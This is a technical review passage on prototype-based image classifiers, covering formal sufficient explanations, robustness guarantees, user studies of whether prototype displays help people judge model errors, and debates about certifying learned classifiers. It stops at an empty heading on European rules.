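Comparing whole images, as IDEAL does with frozen foundation models, avoids misplaced boxes. But two photographs can also have similar vectors for a reason that nobody can see. None of these studies repeats the compression experiment with a foundation model. A simple version would be easy to run on any prototype classifier by compressing a few hundred test images, classifying them again and counting how often the nearest prototype changes.

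## What can be proved from a match?

Even if a prototype represents what a person thinks it does, finding it in a photograph may not be enough to determine the classifier's decision. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a hypothetical ProtoPNet that distinguishes emperor penguins from royal penguins. For each of five prototypes, the network takes the highest similarity score found anywhere in the photograph.

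| Prototype | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | Score in photograph A | Score in photograph B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor's yellow neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back, white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal yellow crests | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |

For photograph A, the weighted sums are

$$\text{emperor: } 10 \cdot 1 + 10 \cdot 3 + 7 \cdot 1 = 47, \qquad \text{royal: } 5 \cdot 1 + 10 \cdot 8 + 15 \cdot 2 = 115,$$

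so the network answers "royal penguin". A display limited to the best match would give the royal beak, with its score of 8, as the reason. It would also imply that no other prototype scored more than 8.

All of this is also true of photograph B. Its royal total is also 115, but its emperor total is $10 \cdot 6 + 10 \cdot 7 + 7 \cdot 1 = 137$, and the network classifies it as "emperor penguin". The two photographs differ only in the scores that the display leaves out.

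### What would be enough?

A *sufficient explanation* is one such that every input satisfying it receives the same class. If $\phi$ is the condition that the explanation imposes, $\kappa$ the classifier and $c$ the class it assigned, then

$$\phi(x) \Rightarrow \kappa(x) = c \quad \text{for every input } x.$$

The a fortiori rule for precedents has a similar form, but it derives an outcome from earlier cases, whereas this condition is about what the classifier will compute.

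Researchers call explanations with such guarantees *abductive*. For images, they have usually looked for a set of pixels that fixes the class whatever the other pixels are. A list of pixels is hard to read, and finding one for a neural network requires a theorem prover to do a lot of computation. Soria and colleagues instead put the condition on the network's internal vectors. Their *abductive latent explanation* lists prototype scores, or distances between prototypes and parts of the image, that together guarantee the class.

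The simplest method adds prototypes in order of score and checks the worst case after each addition. For the penguin in photograph A, the list starts with the royal beak at 8, and every other score could be anywhere from 0 to 8. In the worst case for "royal", the crests score 0 and the other three prototypes score 8. The emperor total is then 216 and the royal total 120, so the royal beak alone does not guarantee that the classifier chooses "royal".

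The next prototype on the list is the neck patch, at 3, so no remaining score can exceed 3. Even in the worst case, the royal total of $5 \cdot 3 + 10 \cdot 8 + 15 \cdot 0 = 95$ exceeds the emperor total of $10 \cdot 3 + 10 \cdot 3 + 7 \cdot 3 = 81$. "Royal beak at 8, neck patch at 3, nothing else above 3" is therefore a sufficient explanation.

The neck patch is evidence for the emperor penguin, but the guarantee still depends on it, because the patch's low score limits all the scores below it. A display that shows only evidence for the assigned class would leave the patch out.

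### Limiting many distances with a few

A list of scores leaves a wide range of possible scores for every prototype that isn't on it. The distances between prototypes can narrow that range. Prototypes are fixed after training, so anyone with the model can compute these distances.

Take a latent patch $z$ (the vector for one cell of the image grid), a prototype $p_j$ at a known distance from it, and any other prototype $p_i$. The direct route from $z$ to $p_i$ can't be longer than the detour through $p_j$, which gives an upper limit:

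$$d(z, p_i) \leq d(z, p_j) + d(p_j, p_i).$$

The same holds for the route from $p_j$ to $p_i$ with a detour through $z$, and for the route from $z$ to $p_j$ with a detour through $p_i$. Rearranging those two inequalities gives a lower limit:

$$d(z, p_i) \geq \lvert d(z, p_j) - d(p_j, p_i) \rvert.$$

Suppose the prototypes for the royal and emperor beaks are 6 apart, and a patch is at distance 1 from the royal prototype. The patch must then be between 5 and 7 from the emperor prototype. ProtoPNet's formula gives the patch a score of 0.69 for the royal beak and between 0.02 and 0.04 for the emperor beak, so the one known distance practically rules out an emperor beak there. If the patch were 5 from the royal prototype, it could be anywhere from 1 to 11 from the emperor prototype, which rules out very little.

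For each prototype, ProtoPNet keeps only the highest score across all patches. If none of a patch's distances to the prototypes are known, that patch could match any of them. An explanation of this kind therefore needs at least one patch–prototype pair for every patch, which means at least 49 pairs on a 7 × 7 grid.

If the patch's distances to two prototypes are known, the patch must lie where two spheres meet, one centred on each prototype. If the prototypes are 6 apart and the patch is 5 from each, the spheres meet in a ring of radius $\sqrt{5^2 - 3^2} = 4$ around the midpoint. Soria and colleagues enclose the ring in a ball of the same radius and use the ball to limit the patch's distance to a third prototype. If the third prototype is 10 from the midpoint, the patch must be between 6 and 14 from it.

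| Position of the third prototype | Limits from the ball | Limits from the triangle inequality |
|---|---|---|
| At right angles to the line through the other two | 6 to 14 | 5.4 to 15.4 |
| On that line | 6 to 14 | 8 to 12 |

Neither method is always better.

Both use the same search, which has two passes.

1. The forward pass adds the closest pair that is not yet on the list and recomputes all the limits. It stops when no rival class can win, even if every score takes the value within its limits that favours the rival most.
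2. The backward pass tries to remove each pair and puts it back if the guarantee fails without it.

When the search ends, every pair on the list is needed, though a different list might be shorter. The search doesn't require a theorem prover, and the computation it takes grows with the square of the list's length.

### How long are guaranteed explanations?

Soria and colleagues trained a ProtoPNet with ten prototypes per class on each of seven datasets. The table gives average lengths for six of them, first for lists of prototype scores and then for lists of pairs found with the triangle inequality. For all but CIFAR-10, they computed the lists of pairs for only five images per class. The last column gives the number of patches times the number of prototypes.

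| Dataset | Scores needed: correct / wrong predictions | Pairs needed: correct / wrong predictions | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 37 / 62 | 6.6 / 19 | 100 |
| CIFAR-100 | 868 / 941 | 277 / 394 | 1,000 |
| Flowers | 194 / 526 | 395 / 974 | 16,320 |
| Pets | 68 / 123 | 749 / 18,130 | 18,130 |
| Cars | 12 / 141 | 992 / 31,634 | 96,040 |
| Birds | 217 / 352 | 671 / 98,000 | 98,000 |

MNIST, the seventh dataset, is the only one where ten scores were enough on average (the average was 8.8). The paper also reports 6.2 pairs for MNIST, which is hard to reconcile with a grid of 16 patches that each need at least one pair.

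A score and a pair are different units, because a prototype's highest score also limits how well it matches every other patch. To compare the two columns, Soria and colleagues multiply the number of scores by the number of patches. For correctly classified birds, this gives about 10,600, compared with 671 pairs.

An explanation with 671 pairs, or even 217 scores, is too long for people to read. Soria and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the length reflects how prototype networks work, not a limitation of their method. This is only partly right, because the length also depends heavily on how tight the limits are. For correct predictions on CIFAR-10, the same network needs 37 scores or 6.6 pairs. The worst case also lets every score take its most damaging value at once, although there may be no image that produces that combination, so a tighter method might find shorter explanations.

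The same gap affects a stronger claim in *Towards Abductive Latent Explanations*, a 2025 workshop paper by the same group. The paper reports that guaranteeing a decision by a less accurate bird network took 427 scores on average, and that ten were never enough. It concludes that for every ten-prototype explanation, some sample matches the explanation but is predicted to belong to another class. The check establishes that a set of *scores* with this property exists, which is weaker than finding a photograph that produces them. Still, a display that claims to give the reason for a decision should not rely on the unproven assumption that such combinations are impossible.

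Wrong predictions needed longer explanations than correct ones in every dataset where the sample contained any errors. For birds and pets, wrong predictions needed every pair, so the only guaranteed explanation was the complete table of distances. The paper's text makes the same claim about flowers, but its table gives an average of 973.5 pairs out of 16,320. Soria and colleagues suggest that a long explanation could warn of uncertainty.

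An explanation's length probably reflects how narrowly the winning class leads, since a narrow lead requires tight limits. Anyone can read the lead directly from the class totals, and the paper doesn't test whether length adds any information beyond that. A short explanation also doesn't show that the answer is right. Explanations for wrongly classified cars use about a third of all pairs on average, so at least some of those mistakes had a guaranteed explanation much shorter than the complete table.

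### Beyond Euclidean distance

Many newer prototype networks measure similarity in other ways. Soria, Grastien and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond L2*, work out limits for several of them.

TesNet, for example, compares two vectors by the cosine of the angle between them. One minus the cosine breaks the triangle inequality, so it isn't a true distance. Two 45° steps that add up to 90° give 0.29 each, or 0.59 together, but the direct 90° step gives 1. The angle itself obeys the inequality, so if a patch is 20° from one prototype, and that prototype is 90° from a second, the patch is between 70° and 110° from the second. The cosine of that angle is between 0.34 and −0.34.

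PIP-Net's scores for each patch add up to 1, so a score of 0.90 on one prototype leaves at most 0.10 for any other, and proving this requires no geometry. If a network describes each prototype as a bell-shaped distribution with the same width in every direction, its likelihoods can be converted back to distances.

The table shows how many prototype scores a guarantee needed on the bird photographs, on average.

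| Network | Scores needed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net | 18 | 82.7% |
| TesNet | 58 | 86.8% |
| ProtoPool | 67 | 82.5% |
| ProtoPNet with bell-shaped prototypes | 95 | 81.4% |
| ProtoPNet | 314 | 83.9% |

A patient person could read a list of eighteen scores. PIP-Net benefits because most weights in its final layer are zero and none is negative, so few prototypes can add to a rival class's score. But the standard deviation for PIP-Net is 38, so some of its explanations must be much longer. On flowers, it needed 103 scores with the best of the methods tried.

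The geometric methods became very slow on bird photographs. Enclosing spheres took about 41 minutes per photograph for ProtoPNet, and both geometric methods exceeded the time limit for TesNet and for the bell-shaped prototypes. *Beyond L2* doesn't report results separately for correct and wrong predictions, so it doesn't show whether wrong ones need longer explanations in these networks too.

### How far can an input move before its class changes?

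For a classifier that simply picks the class of the nearest prototype, a much shorter proof answers a different question. Suppose the nearest prototype of the assigned class is at distance 3 and the nearest prototype of any other class is at distance 5. If someone changes the input by an amount of size $\delta$, the triangle inequality limits what can happen to both distances. The distance of 3 can grow to at most $3 + \delta$, and the distance to any rival can shrink to no less than $5 - \delta$. The class can't change as long as

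$$3 + \delta < 5 - \delta, \quad \text{that is, } \delta < 1.$$

In general, the safe distance is half the gap, $(d^- - d^+)/2$, where $d^+$ and $d^-$ are distances, not squared distances. *Fast Adversarial Robustness Certification of Nearest Prototype Classifiers for Arbitrary Seminorms* (Saralajew, Holdijk and Villmann, 2020) proves this for a broad family of distance measures.

The limit can't be improved if only the two distances are known. Suppose the input is at 0 on a line, with its own prototype at −3 and the rival at 5. The boundary is halfway between the prototypes, at 1, so a change of 1 reaches it. If the prototypes are at 3 and 5 instead, the distances are the same but the boundary is at 4, so the guarantee is still valid but far too cautious.

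Saralajew and colleagues tested the guarantee with learning vector quantization, using prototypes that are points in the space of images. On MNIST, they allowed every pixel to change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 128 prototypes per digit, the classifier misclassified 3.66% of the unaltered test images. For 79.42% of the images, it was right and provably stayed right under any change within the limit. For another 16.39%, it was already wrong or an attack succeeded. The remaining 4% or so had neither a proof nor a successful attack.

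Training matters as much as the decision rule. A related classifier, trained with the usual cross-entropy loss, misclassified only 1.70% of the unaltered images, but the attack succeeded on every test image.

The guarantee takes almost no computation. One established competing method needs 15 seconds for a single CIFAR-10 photograph, and in that time the prototype classifier can process the whole test set. But comparing photographs pixel by pixel gives poor accuracy. The classifier that Saralajew and colleagues tested against changes of up to 8/255 misclassified 59.35% of unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs, far more than IDEAL with its frozen foundation model.

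### Why an encoder breaks the guarantee for pixels

When an encoder $f$ processes the input first, the classifier measures the distances from $f(x)$ to the prototypes. The proof still holds, but the safe distance of 1 now applies to changes in $f(x)$, and a small change in the photograph may move $f(x)$ much further than 1.

To carry the guarantee back to the pixels, we would need a number $L$ that limits how much the encoder can stretch any change:

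$$\lVert f(x + \delta) - f(x) \rVert \leq L \, \lVert \delta \rVert.$$

The safe distance in pixels would then be $1/L$. A simple way to get $L$ is to multiply together the maximum factors by which each layer can stretch a distance. If each of 20 layers can at most double a distance, $L$ is $2^{20}$, or about a million, and the safe distance shrinks to about a millionth. The real encoder may stretch distances far less than that, but guaranteeing a larger safe distance requires proving a smaller $L$.

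Hoffmann and colleagues demonstrated the danger by moving prototype matches with noise that people don't notice. Saralajew and colleagues leave extending their idea to neural networks for future work.

Abductive latent explanations have a related limit. They cover every possible image, but only through the encoder's vectors, and the workshop paper explicitly assumes that the encoder represents the image properly. If altered pixels make a bird's stomach match the head prototype, the photograph may satisfy a condition on the "head" score, and the classifier will then predict the guaranteed class. The proof remains valid even though a reader would wrongly think that the bird's head had matched the prototype.

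### Patterns of active neurons

Another kind of proof uses no reference cases. In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2023) describe a class by which of the network's neurons are active, meaning that their output is positive. For each digit, they list the neurons active in at least 99% of its training images and those active in at most 1%. The two lists form a pattern, which an input follows if every neuron on the first list is active and every neuron on the second is inactive. The other neurons can be in either state. In this report's terms, the pattern is a reference type whose components are neurons.

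A theorem prover then confirmed that a small network classifies every possible input following the pattern for the digit 1 as "1". According to the paper's table, 959 of the 1,135 test images of a 1 (84%) follow the pattern, and no test image of another digit does. By comparison, proofs about small neighbourhoods of training images cover hardly any new images. In one example, the nearest training image was 0.53 away from a test image, measured by the largest change in any pixel, but a change of 0.2 to that training image was enough to make the network classify it as "8".

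The abstract gives the 84% as a figure for all of MNIST, but it applies only to the digit 1. For the other digits, between 71% and 82% of the test images follow their patterns. A looser pattern for the 1 includes only the neurons that behave the same way in all the training images. It covers 99% of the test images, but the prover found inputs that follow it and are assigned another class. The stricter pattern can therefore be guaranteed because it excludes some ordinary handwriting. It is also a list of neurons with no stated meaning, so a person can't compare it with the image.

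### A proof can guarantee a wrong answer

The three kinds of proof cover different inputs and leave different things unchecked.

| Proof | What it guarantees | What it leaves unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Abductive latent explanation | Every image whose scores or distances meet the listed conditions gets the same class. | Whether the prototypes represent what their names suggest |
| Safe distance for nearest-prototype classifiers | No smaller change alters the class. | Changes measured in another way, such as changes to pixels behind an encoder |
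| Activation pattern | Every input that follows the pattern gets the class. | Inputs that don't follow it |

None of these proofs shows that the class is right. If a handwritten 4 lies at distance 3 from a prototype of a 9 and at distance 5 from the nearest prototype of a 4, the classifier wrongly labels it a 9, and the proof guarantees that the label will stay 9 after any change smaller than 1.

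Geng and colleagues show an MNIST test image labeled 7 that, by their account, follows the verified pattern for a 1, though their table lists such images only for the looser pattern. They suspect the label is wrong because the image could pass for a 1, but a proof can't determine whether the label or the pattern is right. The figure of 79.42% for the MNIST classifier does include correctness, because Saralajew and colleagues compared each answer with a human label before counting it. Anyone offering such a proof as evidence for approval would also have to supply those labels.

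## Do people judge better when they see the comparison?

A person who sees a classifier's answer still has to decide whether to act on it. Studies suggest that people like being shown a comparison with reference cases and, with reservations, that it helps them predict the model's answers. Most of the evidence suggests that it doesn't help them notice the model's errors. People make better decisions when they see the model's answer than when they decide alone, but there is little evidence that adding the comparison improves their decisions further.

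### The argument from psychology

Karolczak and Stefanowski base their case for prototypes on the "mental centroid" that they attribute to Rosch and on Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. They argue that people need slow thinking to interpret a ranked list of feature weights, but can recognise a typical case at a glance and save slow thinking for cases that look odd. Doctors, for example, have "illness scripts", mental pictures of how a disease usually presents. If the prototype clashes with a doctor's own picture, that should make her stop and examine the case.

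They also count the *representativeness heuristic* in favour of prototypes. This is the habit of judging how probable something is by how closely it resembles a typical case. They warn that people who see no prototype may imagine a biased one, but they don't warn that the heuristic itself is well known for leading people to ignore how common each class is. Showing people a real prototype doesn't prevent this. Suppose one weld in 100 is faulty, and 90% of faulty welds and 10% of sound ones resemble the prototype of a fault. Among 1,000 welds, 9 faulty and 99 sound ones resemble it, so only about 8% of the welds that resemble it are faulty. An inspector who judges by resemblance will probably guess a much higher figure.

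Karolczak and Stefanowski concede that the cognitive benefits remain "largely unproven in applied, high-stress settings".

### Do people like the explanation?

On the whole, people judge better when they see the comparison. Poché and colleagues report that people in user studies generally found similar examples more convincing than other explanations. But an explanation can also be convincing when the model is wrong.

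*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) reports 19 online experiments, with 50 people each, that tested ProtoPNet, ProtoTree and two heatmap methods, Grad-CAM and BagNet. When asked at the end, participants said they would prefer a model without explanations only if it were more accurate, on average by 6.2% for low-risk uses such as identifying birds and by 10.9% for high-risk uses such as driving. These averages include the heatmap methods, so they reflect a preference for explanations in general. Participants rated their understanding between "fair" and "good", and lowered the rating slightly after learning how well they had done.

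### Do the matched parts look alike to people?

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, studied this with online workers who had passed a qualifying test. They used six networks and photographs of birds, cars, and several kinds of cats and dogs. In one experiment, participants saw two prototypes at a time and chose the one whose marked region better identified the subject, or both, or neither. In another, they saw two matches at a time, each pairing a prototype with the region of a new photograph that the network had matched to it. They chose the match whose two regions were closer in meaning, or both, or neither. The last column gives the results of a prediction test.

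| Network | Prototypes accepted | Matches judged alike | Model's answer predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% | 96.0% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% | 89.9% |
| SPARROW (another ProtoPNet variant) | 51.8% | 36.7% | 85.4% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% | not tested |
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% | 92.9% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.8% |

Participants accepted most of the prototypes but thought fewer than half of the matches looked alike, even though these matches mattered most to each classification. The photographs were unaltered, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues had to craft noise to make a head prototype match a bird's stomach. Kim and colleagues found a similar gap for ProtoTree, where participants' similarity ratings had almost no correlation (0.06) with the network's scores.

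A network can classify well even when its prototypes don't closely match the input, because only their relative closeness affects the decision. Davoodi and colleagues trained a TesNet with one prototype for each of seven animal classes. It was about 88% accurate, but its prototypes hardly resembled the image regions they matched.

Prototypes built on foundation models may be easier to recognise. In a small user study in *Tell me why*, on average 86% of a prototype's sampled images fitted a single human category, such as "beak". In *DisParQ* (2026), 120 people rated how consistently each prototype showed one part. On birds, its prototypes scored significantly better than those of both comparison methods. Neither result shows that people would agree with the network's matches on new photographs.

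### Can people predict the model?

For the last column of the table, Davoodi and colleagues showed participants a photograph with its ten highest-scoring prototypes. They labelled each prototype with a number for its class and its score relative to the highest one. Participants guessed which class the network had chosen, and for four of the five networks they were right at least 85% of the time.

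These figures overstate how well people understand the networks, for two reasons. Davoodi and colleagues kept only the photographs for which the ten prototypes alone led to the same answer as the full set, which for ProtoPool on birds was only 12% of the decisions. Participants could also pick the class number that appeared most often near the top without looking at any photograph. This would explain how people could predict ProtoPNet 96% of the time while judging only 40% of its matches to be similar. The result is good evidence that people can follow the arithmetic, but not that they recognise the similarities it is based on. Karolczak and Stefanowski cite the study as evidence that prototype parts "truly" enhance interpretability, but it had no comparison group without prototypes.

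*DisParQ* uses a task without this shortcut. Participants see a prototype beside a new image with four marked regions and have to pick the region that the model matches to the prototype.

*Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) included a control group. One group of 25 people saw prototype images from a program that drives a simulated racing car, while another 25 read only that the car had trained on millions of simulations. The prototypes helped people anticipate when the car would fail, without making them more confident overall. This is encouraging, since it is especially useful to know when a system will fail. But the control group got only text, so any pictures of the track might have helped, even ones that weren't prototypes.

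### Can people tell when the model is wrong?

Kim and colleagues showed participants one prediction at a time with its explanation and asked whether they thought the prediction was correct. The pictures were of birds, and the researchers left out the species names so that participants had to rely on the explanation.

| Explanation | Right predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed |
|---|---|---|
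| Grad-CAM (heatmap) | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| BagNet (heatmap) | 75.6% | 57.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% |

ProtoPNet has the widest gap between the columns, so its explanations carry some information about errors, though too little to be of much use. Suppose a model is right on 80 of 100 photographs. At ProtoPNet's rates, people would accept about 59 of the 80 right answers and reject about 9 of the 20 wrong ones, judging 68 of the 100 correctly. Someone who accepted every answer would judge 80 correctly.

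People did somewhat better when they could compare explanations. In another task, participants saw explanations for four possible species and chose the one they thought was correct. When the model was right, they chose correctly 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree, against 25% by chance. They did best with Grad-CAM, at 71.2%, but their accuracy with it fell to 26.4% on photographs the model had misclassified. Kim and colleagues didn't test the prototype networks on such photographs.

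Davoodi and colleagues object that *HIVE* hid ProtoPNet's scores and marked the matches with misleading rectangles. A better display might raise the figures, but a newer method has the same weakness. According to *EPIC* (2025), which adds prototypes to already trained networks, participants recognised correct predictions significantly better than chance but struggled to identify wrong ones. They also beat chance when they saw explanations for the model's two leading classes and had to choose between them.

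*ProDG* (2026) asks people to choose between an explanation based on the model's leading classes and one based on random classes. This is much easier than rejecting a plausible mistake, because when a classifier is wrong, it usually picks a class similar to the correct one.

### Do people decide better with the comparison?

The largest improvement comes from a study of electroencephalograms (EEGs), recordings of the brain's electrical activity. In *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum* (Barnett, Guo and colleagues, 2022), eight medical workers who were not EEG experts sorted 100 recordings into six patterns, such as seizures. Each person did the task twice, two weeks apart, with and without the model's help, in random order. Average accuracy rose from 47% without help to 71% with it, and all eight people improved.

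The help was a prototype recording and a bar chart of the model's probabilities for each pattern. Nobody saw the bar chart alone, so the entire gain could have come from reading the model's answer off the chart. The test recordings were also ones that experts largely agreed on, which probably made the model's advice more reliable than it would be on an ordinary ward.

Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, tested the effect of a model's predictions separately from the effect of adding explanations. Ten clinicians estimated how far a pregnancy had progressed from 65 ultrasound images of the fetal head, judging by eye instead of measuring as they normally do. They first saw only the images, then also the predictions of an adapted ProtoPNet, and finally the predictions with matching prototypes and heatmaps.

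| What the clinicians saw | Average error | Estimates that agreed with the model | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 23.5 days | 35% | 3.18 |
| Image and prediction | 15.7 days | 70% | 3.33 |
| Image, prediction and prototypes | 14.3 days | 73% | 3.39 |

The predictions reduced the error by almost eight days. The prototypes reduced it by another 1.4 days, which was not statistically significant. With ten people, the study could easily have missed a real effect. The 95% confidence interval for the prototypes' effect, calculated from the ten individual changes, runs from 4.5 days better to 1.7 days worse. Everyone also went through the stages in the same order, so practice may account for some of the last improvement.

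The effect on individual clinicians varied widely around the average. Six did better with the prototypes, by up to 7.1 days, and four did worse, by up to 4.6 days. Neither age nor experience predicted who would benefit. Confidence rose significantly when the prototypes appeared, but accuracy did not.

The comments also cast doubt on whether a clash with a prototype makes people think carefully. One clinician, whose error rose by 4.4 days, wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought". The model's average error was only 9.4 days, so ignoring it was usually a mistake.

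Nicolson and colleagues define *over-reliance* as moving towards the model's estimate when the clinician's first estimate was closer to the truth, and *under-reliance* as failing to move towards the model's estimate when it was closer. In the last stage, under-reliance was more common. Clinicians relied on the model appropriately in 65.8% of cases without prototypes and 69.2% with them, but this difference was again not significant.

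*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) reports a more favourable result. Explanations by example helped people and the model do better together than either did alone, and led to more appropriate reliance than explanations that listed important features. The paper attributes this to the examples giving strong and accurate signs that a prediction was unreliable.

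This doesn't necessarily contradict *HIVE*. If three of the five similar past cases in a display had a different outcome from the one predicted, the reader has an obvious reason to doubt the prediction. When explaining a given species, the ProtoPNet display in *HIVE* showed prototypes of that species. Such prototypes can support a prediction more or less strongly, but they can't support a different answer.

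### Does showing the deviations reduce over-reliance?

No study seems to have tested this directly. A direct test would show one group only the matches and another group both the matches and the deviations, then count how often each group accepted wrong predictions.

Indirect evidence gives some reason to hope that seeing the comparison helps. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review, links over-reliance to time pressure and to explanations that clinicians find highly reassuring. A list of deviations should be less reassuring than a list of matches. In a 2019 study with sketches, Carrie Cai and colleagues compared normative examples, which show what the class normally looks like, with comparative examples, which show similar members of other classes. *Comparables XAI* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports that the comparative examples revealed the system's limitations more effectively.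 However, these examples show cases from rival classes rather than deviations from a reference type, and noticing a system's limits in general is easier than rejecting a particular wrong answer.

Zhang and colleagues' own study comes closest to a test, although it concerns estimating values such as house prices, not classifying. Their display starts from a house with a known price and changes one attribute at a time until it matches the house being valued, showing how each change affects the price. In one example, the first house sold for $600,000. The house being valued is smaller, which takes off $76,800, and in better condition, which adds $2,800. It is also 0.05 miles closer to the city centre, which adds $44,800, for a total of about $571,000. A reader might well ask why 80 metres adds so much, but would have no reason to ask if the display listed the differences without prices.

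People estimated prices more accurately with this display than with similar houses alone. The simpler display already listed every attribute side by side, so the gain came from showing how much each difference changed the model's estimate. A table like the one for the weld, which shows the size of a deviation but not its effect on the decision, may not help as much. Participants also gave narrower ranges for the price, which is an improvement only if the true price still falls inside them as often as people expect.

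Before the main experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked 25 students to think aloud while using the displays. Some found the detailed steps overwhelming and usually kept them collapsed. One said that the adjusted prices had convinced him after a few practice cases and that he felt "lazy" about opening the table again.

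## What can a comparison with reference cases justify in certification?

A display that convinces its users doesn't show that the classifier behind it is fit for use. The certifier also has to judge how the system will perform on every weld it will be used on, while the inspector who sees the display judges one weld at a time.

Standards such as IEC 61508 and its automotive relative ISO 26262 set out how to do this for ordinary safety-related electronics. According to Fresz, Göbels and colleagues (2024) in *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI*, the manufacturer identifies situations that could injure or kill people, assesses the risk of each and uses further methods to avoid systematic errors in the dangerous ones. The manufacturer also has to show that the probability of failure from random faults is below a permitted maximum. An independent body then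 checks that all this meets the standard.

A learned classifier fits this procedure badly because nobody wrote down what it should do with each input. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, 2026) attributes the shortcomings of existing aviation standards to this shift from specifying behavior in requirements to learning it from data. Explaining the classifier's decisions may not make up for the missing requirements.

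### Certifying without explaining

Landgrebe (2022), in *Certifiable AI*, argues that explanations can't fill this gap. By explaining a system, he means understanding causally how it gets from input to output, as exactly as Maxwell's equations account for electromagnetic fields. Deep networks have millions or billions of interacting terms, so nobody can explain them in this sense. He thinks explainable AI instead offers *interpretation*, a text or picture that gives users a subjective sense of what the model is doing. An interpretation is good to the extent that people with a similar background take the same meaning from it. By this definition, a matched pair of patches is an interpretation. Michalski and colleagues ran roughly the kind of test he has in mind when they measured agreement between people labelling patches.

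He wants engineers to state the requirements, build the system as a chain of steps and test it. Some steps may be learned, but the last step should be logic. His example is a chatbot for an electricity company.

1. The early steps, some of them learned, translate a customer's sentence into logical formulas.
2. A theorem prover checks whether a stored target formula follows from them, such as the one for "this customer wants to revoke a contract". It has rules by which "annulment" and "withdrawal" count as revocation.
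3. A rules engine carries out the request. If a sentence has no formula, it goes to a person.

According to Landgrebe, the result is "deterministic, testable, and reliable" even if some of the earlier steps are not deterministic. He later adds the condition that the translations into logic must be correct.

The result depends almost entirely on that condition. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 customers write in, and the system translates 950 sentences correctly, finds no formula for 30 and gets 20 wrong by dropping the "not" in "I do not want to revoke my contract". A person deals with the 30. For the other 20, the theorem prover draws a valid conclusion from a false premise, and the company cancels contracts that people wanted to keep. The last two steps filter out missing translations but can't detect wrong ones. Landgrebe says the translations will be correct because they too contain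 deterministic steps, but a learned step earlier in the chain can still pass on a mistake. With images, the system can misidentify a leg or a pore, which is the grounding problem that Salay and Czarnecki describe.

Classifiers don't really lack determinism, either. A trained network with fixed weights will normally give the same photograph the same answer every time, even when that answer is wrong.

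Landgrebe's comparison with aircraft also supports a more permissive conclusion than his. He points out that engineers can't model exactly how lift works, yet they can specify and test an aircraft, and flying is very safe within the specified conditions. Aircraft certification therefore doesn't require a full causal explanation, and testing under stated conditions might be enough for some networks too. He concedes something similar for quality control in manufacturing, where laws of nature dominate and a learned model can be very precise. Weld inspection is probably closer to that case than to the chatbot, although a photograph of a weld also depends on the lighting and the lens.

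I think the chain is the part of his proposal worth keeping, and a comparison can be its last step. If the factory adopts the rule "reject any weld whose bead is higher than 2.5 mm", anyone can test the rule with a list of numbers. The remaining risk is that the height is measured wrongly, which an engineer can check with a gauge. If the camera reads up to 0.2 mm too low, she can lower the limit to 2.3 mm. She can't do this for a network's internal vector for "bead shape", because there is no gauge for it. This is a good argument for comparing named, measurable components, but it applies only if the comparison makes the decision.

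### What certification experts expect

Fresz and colleagues interviewed 15 people in early 2024 who knew about both AI certification and explainable AI. The researchers recruited them through their own networks, and all came from or lived in Germany, Austria or Switzerland, so the interviews are better evidence of which arguments people make than of how many people hold them.

The experts said explanations had helped them during development to find errors, check whether a model was plausible and understand their data. They disagreed about certification. Some expected explanations to matter little there, because performance thresholds already exist or because explanations of complex systems can't be robust or complete enough. Others argued that certification exists to prevent harmful defects, so a tool that finds defects should count as a small piece of evidence alongside testing, formal verification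 and human inspectors. Nearly all of them thought that explainability can't truly be measured, or at least not without user studies.

Certifiers check whether a manufacturer's evidence meets the standard, but they assume that the evidence is correct. Two experts also worried that an explanation can be incorrect without anyone intending it. For example, a manufacturer could submit ProtoPNet's displays without knowing that the boxes are in the wrong place. Fresz and colleagues ask who would be responsible for noticing such errors. Manufacturers can hardly guarantee at present that such evidence is correct, and certifiers would need detailed knowledge of the methods to check it.

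A third expert pointed out that ordinary software testing relies on the "uniformity hypothesis", the assumption that a test on one input stands for all inputs of the same kind. Reference cases might be used to define these kinds, with a tester trying a few inputs near each prototype and assuming that the rest behave alike. However, the compression experiment of Hoffmann and colleagues showed that inputs that look alike to us may not be alike for the network, so a tester who groups them by eye may test the wrong ones.

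Defenders of interpretable design would answer Landgrebe differently. Cynthia Rudin, who helped develop both the digit network of Li and colleagues and ProtoPNet, has urged people to use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes. Several of the experts also favoured simple, interpretable systems wherever possible. The case for such systems is that an auditor can find a fault without understanding the whole system, as long as she can trace a decision. Two examples support this. Classification-by-Components made the misreading of the altered 4 easy to trace, and much of the conflict in the COMPAS data could be traced to two landmarks.

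Even Landgrebe's own survey includes an example of a fault found through interpretation, though the method was applied after training. Heatmaps revealed that a network recognised horses by a printed note on the photographs, and when researchers put the note on pictures of cars, the network classified the cars as horses. Landgrebe accepts that interpretations can help people understand a model's limits. The two sides disagree less about whether interpretations can reveal faults than about what to conclude when someone looks for faults and finds none.

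### What European rules say about explanations

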